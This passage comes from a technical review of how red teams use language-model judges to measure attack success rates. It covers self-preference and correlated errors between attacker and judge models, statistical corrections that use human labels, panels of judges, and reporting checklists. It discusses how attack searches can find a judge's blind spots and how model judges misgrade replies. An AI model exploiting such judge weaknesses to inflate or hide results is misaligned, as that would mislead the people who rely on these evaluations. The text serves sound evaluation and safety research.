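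*RankJudge* (2026) uses a simpler version, in which 21 judges compared conversations generated by GPT-5.5 and then a new set generated by Claude Opus 4.7. When the generator changed, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh in the ranking of judges and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. This is a clear own-pair effect on the judges' measured performance, but it may not be favouritism, since a generator might find it easier to spot differences that it created. Tang and colleagues' deviation in *VirtualCrime* applies the same subtraction to four judges and eight attackers.

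### Why human labels are still needed

An interaction can appear even if no judge treats its own model's attacks differently. Suppose that in every 100 attempts, attacker A gets 18 clear successes and 12 borderline replies, while attacker B gets 17 and 3. Judge A passes every borderline reply and judge B passes a third of them, whichever model wrote the attack. Judge A then passes 30% of attacker A's attempts and 20% of attacker B's, and judge B passes 22% and 18%, as in the table.

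The meaning of these six points depends on how people label the borderline replies. If they label them successes, judge A was right about every one and judge B missed most of them. If they label them failures, judge A's false positive rate is 14.6% on attacker A's attempts and 3.6% on attacker B's, while judge B's rates are 4.9% and 1.2%. Both judges' rates are then about four times as high on attacker A's attempts, which suggests that the replies attacker A gets are harder to grade and that judge A is more lenient about such replies in general. It would still be unclear why attacker A gets so many of them. Attacker A and judge A may share a criterion for success, or this may be coincidence. Comparing attacker A with other attackers of similar strength would help distinguish the two explanations.

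An outside panel of models, as in *Beyond the Surface*, can replace human labels only if it is unbiased, because comparing the judge with the panel cannot reveal a bias they share. For this reason, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings of 300 responses as its main standard, although model judges rated all 2,500. A red team can label a sample in the same way, as long as it includes replies on which the judges agree, because labelling only the disagreements would miss every error they share.

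Mikhailov and colleagues used a benchmark of 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages to test whether judges favoured answers from their own model family more than human annotators and control judges did. Nine of the 12 related pairs of judge and answering model showed this preference, mainly on naturalness and overall quality. The results are good evidence that family preference can remain in a careful comparison, but they provide little evidence about harm, because annotators called 94.6% of the pairs a tie on safety.

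### Measuring dependence between models

Crossed designs test for effects of particular model pairs. Other recent methods measure how much models' judgments depend on each other in general. A first step is to measure how much models agree about text that none of them wrote. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different developers score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures. The models' scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.52, ranging from 0.85 for sentiment to 0.23 for a count of specific words. The prompt for that count had the most explicit rules.

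On average, 34% of the variation in scores came from real differences between calls, which the models agreed on. Another 33% came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and the remaining 32% came from models reacting differently to particular calls. In red teaming, this last kind of variation could be mistaken for shared-model bias. The models tested were inexpensive models from late 2025, and newer ones disagreed less but still substantially.

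Averaging the seven models' scores gave a reliable ranking of the calls on ten of the 13 measures, but reliable absolute scores on only five. An attack success rate is an absolute score, so a panel of judges may be better at ranking attackers than at estimating their success rates.

#### Failing together on easy questions

Two models will often fail the same question because it is hard. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, therefore look for joint failures beyond what difficulty would explain. They estimate each question's difficulty from how many other models fail it, and use that to predict each model's own chance of failing, p₁ and p₂. Their index is the average over all questions of

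easiness × (joint failure − p₁ × p₂)

where joint failure is 1 if both models fail and 0 otherwise. Take a question that 90% of other models answer correctly and that each of the two has a 10% chance of failing. If both fail, it contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.89. On a question that only 20% answer correctly, with an 80% chance of failure for each, a joint failure adds just 0.07. A second index, for multiple-choice questions, measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer, after allowing for wrong answers that attract everyone.

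The team applied both indices to 18 models from six families and found dependence within and between families. They then tested whether three of the models, acting as judges, were less precise when grading models they depended on. The correlations between dependence and this loss of precision were 0.508 and 0.520 on a set of exam questions, and 0.441 and 0.457 on a set of mathematics problems. An ordinary correlation between the models' errors barely predicted the loss of precision.

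These results are encouraging but less solid than they look. The first index has an adjustable weight on easiness, and for mathematics only one of the six settings tried gave a significant result. Some of the correlation could also come from weak models, because giving fewer correct answers both lowers a model's precision and gives it more chances to fail alongside others. The indices added little as a correction. Weighting judges by both dependence and accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 84.7% to 88.2%, but weighting by accuracy alone raised it to 88.1%.

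A red team could adapt the first index by replacing exam questions with human-labelled replies and counting how often the search scorer and final judge are both wrong. The second index doesn't work for pass-or-fail verdicts because each reply has only one possible wrong verdict.

#### When the reference shares the judges' errors

Checking judges against a reference set works only if the reference doesn't share their mistakes. Labels that a related model helped write could make a biased judge look accurate. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to measure this overlap. In the paper's model, each judge's score is the sum of the reply's true quality, an error common to all the judges, and an error of its own. Each reference contains true quality and an unknown amount of the common error.

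With at least two judges and two references, the variance of true quality is

(K × P − M₁ × M₂) ÷ (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

Let K be the covariance between judges, P the covariance between the references, and M₁ and M₂ the covariances between the judges' average and each reference. If K is 1.8, P is 1.1, M₁ is 1.2 and M₂ is 1.4, the true-quality variance is (KP − M₁M₂) ÷ (K + P − M₁ − M₂) = 0.30 ÷ 0.30 = 1. The variance of the judges' common error is then 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. The covariance with that error is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 for the first reference and 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 for the second, so the second reference shares more of the judges' error.

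Sunkavalli gives three tests of whether the statistical model fits. The first checks that all pairs of judges have similar covariances, and it needs at least three judges. The second checks that different pairs of references give the same answer, and it needs at least three references. The third compares the covariance between judges in the same model family with the covariance between judges from different families. Any excess within families is an estimate of the error that judges in a family share. This test is the most relevant when the attacker and judge are related, and it reliably detected family errors in simulations.

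The estimator hasn't yet worked on real data. Sunkavalli tried a panel of three human raters and another of six language models from six providers, and both failed the first test. For the language models, he had built references with known contamination of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Ignoring the failed test gave estimates of 0.887, 0.960 and 1.026, the last of which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. All three tests also miss any error that affects every judge, such as one caused by a shared grading prompt.

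Ordinary red-teaming data wouldn't qualify. Sunkavalli shows that if judges and references all use ordered categories, such as a five-point scale, the contamination can't be recovered however many references there are. A pass-or-fail verdict is the coarsest such scale. At least three references would need continuous scores. Even then, a clean reference looked substantially contaminated in his simulations with about 430 items.

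## Designs and corrections that reduce the bias

Because tests for common method variance are so unreliable, survey researchers prefer to prevent it through study design. Podsakoff and colleagues advise them to identify what two measures have in common and remove it. The usual methods are to collect the measures from different people or records, separate them in time, protect respondents' anonymity and vary the answer scales. Most of these remedies have a counterpart in red teaming, but each deals with only part of the problem. For example, hiding who wrote an attack won't help if the attacker and judge make the same mistakes about what counts as harm.

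### A different judge, or a fresh session

A team can use a final judge from a different developer than the attacker's. That judge should not favour the attacker's writing as its own, but it may still repeat many of the search scorer's mistakes. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the errors of two models from the same developer correlated at about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers, and the closest pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.60. A team would do better to measure how often a candidate judge repeats the scorer's mistakes on labelled replies than to choose a judge by its developer.

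A new judge also can't undo the selection that took place during the search. Some survey researchers split a work team at random and take one measure from each half. A red team could similarly use the search only to choose prompts, then send each chosen prompt to the target again and grade the new replies. A prompt that the scorer kept because of one chance misgrading will usually fail the second time. But a prompt that reliably produces replies the scorer misjudges will still pass if the final judge misjudges them too.

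A team that keeps the same model can at least have it grade in a new session. This removes the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated what they had just done. People need a longer break for the same benefit. According to Podsakoff and colleagues, a gap of an hour between two questionnaires doesn't have an appreciable effect, but a gap of three weeks to a month does. Even then, it is unclear whether the delay reduces leniency or habitual ways of answering. A new session doesn't change a model's general leniency or its beliefs about what counts as harm.

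### A criterion fixed before the search

If the bank's criterion is only that the assistant "behaves unsafely", a model that is both attacker and judge can apply its own standard in both roles. A criterion that explicitly covers confirming transactions on another customer's account leaves less room for interpretation. The team should write the criterion before the search starts, so that they aren't tempted to widen it later because they find the reply about the $2,000 transfer alarming.

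Judges that apply the same badly worded criterion will tend to make the same errors. Sunkavalli advises against using his estimator when every judge has the same prompt template. A team could word the criterion differently for the search scorer and the final judge, much as survey designers vary answer scales, but there is little evidence that this would help much. When Kohli reworded the prompt or reversed the order of the answer options, the average error correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. It rose to 0.46 when the judges reasoned step by step. However, all nine judges received the same prompt each time, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when judges have different prompts.

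### Hiding the attacker's writing

Showing the judge only the original goal and the target's reply blocks most of the effect of any preference for the attacker's style. It also prevents a cover story meant for the target from influencing the judge's verdict. It does not correct mistakes that the attacker and judge share because they are the same model.

The judge may also lose information it needs if its input leaves out the attacker's question. For example, the reply "Yes, that would go through" is a breach if the attacker asked about a transfer from another customer's account, but the reply alone doesn't show that. A person or an unrelated model could give the judge a short, neutral summary of what the attacker asked.

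Another approach is to disguise the text. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their choices. Each model then judged pairs of answers that included its own. The main test used pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right.

An outside model replaced two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms. Human raters compared 500 original answers with the altered versions and found no difference in quality, but the judges chose the correct answer more often after the change. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and Kimi-K2's from 28.8% to 32.2%.

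A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. When the judge paraphrased the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style, it recognised its own answer more often and was more likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agrees with when it has no stylistic clues. Rewording can't remove this preference without changing what the answer says.

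The synonyms helped modestly and unevenly. Across all pairs with exactly one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the more capable judges. Roytburg and colleagues applied their replacement control to this design and found excess self-preference of about 6 to 8 points for Llama-4-Scout, but negative values for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two smaller models may have had no self-preference to remove.

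Paraphrasing the reply is riskier in red teaming because the reply is the evidence being judged. A paraphrase could omit the one step that makes a set of instructions usable, or remove a warning that would have changed the verdict. Leaving out the attack prompt is simpler and safer than rewriting the reply.

### Outcomes that a program can check

For some goals, a program can replace the judge. The bank's team could give the other customer an invented balance of $48,213.77 and search every reply for that number. In tests of an AI agent, a program could check whether the agent sent a forbidden email. These checks aren't biased toward any model's writing, and they don't rely on the search scorer's criteria for compliance.

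Programs make different mistakes from model judges. The balance check would miss a reply that spelled the number out in words, and it would also miss the confirmation of the $2,000 transfer. Podsakoff and colleagues similarly caution that objective records of job performance may capture only some of what matters. Some goals, such as producing persuasive misinformation, may have no simple outcome to check.

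If a language model writes the grading program, it can reintroduce that model's assumptions. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had GPT-4o write 30 grading programs for qualities such as safety and readability. They warn that such programs can have systematic biases because they apply fixed rules.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

A team can also measure the judge's errors and correct for them. Rearranging the formula for the expected success rate gives

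estimated true rate = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in this form and notes that it requires a true positive rate above the false positive rate. In the earlier example with a reported rate of 13.5%, the estimate is (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10, which is the true rate.

Multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, as the Schwinn group did, leaves out successes that the judge rejected. In 1,000 attempts with 100 successes, the judge passes 135 attempts, of which 90 are real successes. Its precision is two-thirds, so the reported rate of 13.5% becomes 9%. The true rate is 10% because the judge rejected ten successes.

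Precision is also a poor basis for correcting results on another target. Suppose only 1% of attacks on a stronger target succeed. With the same error rates, the judge labels 5.85% of attacks successful. Multiplying by the earlier target's precision gives 3.9%, almost four times the true rate, while the formula gives (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows in simulations that several other corrections become biased when success is more common in the labelled set than in the test set. The formula stays unbiased if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

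#### Which replies to label

People need to label some of the replies that the judge rejected, because those include any successes it missed. They can label different shares of the rejected and passed replies if they weight the results to account for it. Suppose they label all 135 passed replies and find 90 successes, then label 173 of the 865 rejected replies and find two. They labeled one in five rejected replies, so each of those two successes represents five. The estimated total is therefore 100 successes, and the judge's true positive rate is 90%. Without weighting, the rate would appear to be 90 out of 92, or 98%.

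The corrected rate can be much less certain than the raw one. If the team measures the error rates on 100 successes and 100 failures, the 95% confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 3% to 15%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, because nine in ten attacks fail. Under their rule for dividing up the labels, the team would label between four and five failures for every success.

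Human labels alone may be better. Labelling 200 randomly chosen replies and ignoring the judge would give an interval of roughly 6% to 14%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preference data from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. The correction is more useful when the judge is very accurate, or when the team can reuse the error rates across many large tests.

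The formula can also produce impossible results. With a false positive rate of 5%, a reported rate of 3% gives an estimate of −2.4%. This suggests that the true rate is low or that the error rates don't apply to this test. A reported rate of zero can be even less informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge for AI agents that handle transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns, so its report of zero failures was almost no evidence of how many there were. In the paper's illustration, a reported rate of 10% from a judge this insensitive would imply a true rate of 29% to 56%.

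### Separate error rates for each attacker and judge

The correction removes shared-model bias only if the team measures the judge's error rates on replies to that attacker. In the earlier case, the judge wrongly counts 15% of failed attacks as successes when its own model wrote them, and the reported rate is 22.5%. If the team uses the 5% false positive rate it measured on other models' attacks, the corrected rate is 20.6%, still about twice the true rate. Using the 15% rate gives the true rate, (0.225 − 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.15) = 10%.

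Teams often assume that a judge's error rates are constant. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's accuracy on 164 labelled pairs of review comments and used it to correct results for 65,704 pairs. The paper acknowledges this assumption.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's verdicts on two models with one set of error rates can make the comparison less accurate. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both results with the same error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49.

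The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The difference between its true and false positive rates was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates for the two models moved the estimated gap close to zero, with a confidence interval from −64 to +53 points. This avoided overstating the certainty of the result, but the judge was still too weak to be useful.

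Fiedler's second judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also worse at grading the Gemma model's answers. Mistral Large showed a gap almost as large, so the cause was probably that these answers were harder to grade, rather than that the judge and the model shared a family.

A team with four attackers and three judges needs only four sets of labelled replies to measure all twelve pairs, because every judge can grade the same sets. If the search scorer or target changes, the replies may become harder to judge, so the team should check the error rates again.

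### What a panel of judges adds

Another option is to have several models vote. The benefit depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose nine judges each wrongly pass 15% of failed replies. A majority will wrongly pass only about 0.6% of the failures if the judges' errors are independent, but still 15% if they all make the same errors.

Kohli summarises this dependence with a formula from survey sampling. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation c,

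effective number of votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

On a test of choosing the better of two answers, the correlation c was 0.44, so the nine judges counted as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 votes. Adding judges soon stops helping, because the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1 ÷ c, or about 2.3 here. On another task, where c was 0.39, five judges provided 90% of the effective votes of all nine.

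The panel beat its best single judge on only one of four datasets, by 0.2 percentage points, and lost by 2.5 to 6.5 points on the other three. Giving more weight to accurate judges barely helped. The best of the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Still, a team needs labels to know which judge is best. Without them, it can use a panel to avoid relying on a single bad judge. On the dataset where the panel narrowly won, individual judges' accuracy ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, and the panel scored 72.0%. A panel can also limit the influence of a judge related to the attacker. In a majority vote of three, that judge changes the result only when the other two disagree. Requiring four votes out of five, as the AI4I study did, excludes more false successes but is likely to miss more real ones.

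#### Modelling what the judges share

CARE is designed to separate true quality from hidden influences that affect several judges, such as a preference for long answers. It estimates both from patterns in the judges' scores, without human labels. As with the method factor in survey research, one of the shared influences must be identified as the real quality. By default, the version for continuous scores uses the strongest. If every judge treated fictional framing as harmless, the method could count that shared error as part of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the default may be wrong.

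CARE was tested on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small models. Its largest reduction in error was 26.8%, relative to majority voting. On that dataset, simple averaging also did much better than majority voting, and CARE's error was only about 9% lower than that of averaging. On the task most like red teaming, choosing the safer of two replies, the better version of CARE was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 69.8% for majority voting and 73.5% for an older method.

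In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer prompts and judge one another's answers in pairs. They used each judge's choices to rate every model. A small neural network then adjusted how much each comparison affected the ratings, to bring every judge's ratings closer to the group's average. On a new set of 100 prompts, the spread between judges fell by 63.4%, and their average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812.

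The simplest alternative, an unadjusted average of the ten judges, correlated with human ratings at 0.89, which makes those results less impressive. When the team removed the information about how closely each answer resembled the judge's own, the judges agreed even more with one another, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510. Zhang and colleagues call this a "false consensus" and acknowledge that their method may reinforce a bias that most judges share. The method also produces relative ratings, which can't be read as an attack success rate.

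### When one model can do both jobs

Some practitioners see no need to separate the roles by default. hamel.dev's *Can I use the same model* (2025), part of a guide to evaluating AI products, argues that using one model for both the main task and the grading is usually fine, because the tasks are different and the judge only needs to match human judgments. The guide recommends checking the judge's true positive and true negative rates on labelled cases that the team did not use to develop it, and trying another model if those rates are poor. It adds that adopting a new provider can take considerable work.

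This argument is sound if the team does the checking. A judge that shares the attacker's model but has known, low error rates is better than an outside judge whose errors nobody has measured. The main difficulty in red teaming is getting the right held-out cases. They should include rejected replies as well as replies that this attacker obtained after a full search, since the search may have found the judge's weak spots. The people labelling the cases shouldn't see the judge's verdicts.

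The acceptable error rates depend on how often attacks on the target succeed. If a judge makes no false positives on 100 replies to failed attacks, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. That hardly matters when half of attacks succeed. If only 1% succeed, a judge with that false positive rate and a true positive rate of 0.90 would produce a measured success rate of nearly 4%. Using one model in both roles is therefore easiest to defend when attacks often succeed, the criterion is narrow, and the team doesn't need to compare its attacker with others. For a comparison, the team also needs labels for the target's replies to the other attackers.

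### What a report should disclose

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) contains 45 questions for documenting the use of a language model as a judge. They cover the model's family and version, the prompt, the criteria, any changes to the criteria after testing, and the evidence that the scores are valid. None directly covers whether the judge's model also produced the material being graded, so a red team would have to add that question. Fiedler's reporting checklist includes the judge's error rates, confidence intervals, whether the results are corrected, and whether different models share one set of error rates.

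For an attack success rate, readers need at least the following:

- the exact model in each role, including the search scorer, and any known links through fine-tuning or training data
- the success criterion, the grading prompt, what the judge could see, and whether any of these changed after the search began
- the number of attempts per goal, and whether the rate counts attempts or goals
- whether the judge graded every reply or only those the search kept
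- the raw rate and any corrected rate, with the judge's true and false positive rates for that attacker
- how many replies people labelled, how the team chose them, and the resulting confidence intervals

A team that can't afford human labels can still disclose the rest and describe its figure as the share of replies that a particular model accepted. If it also shares the discarded replies, other researchers can regrade the whole search with a different judge.
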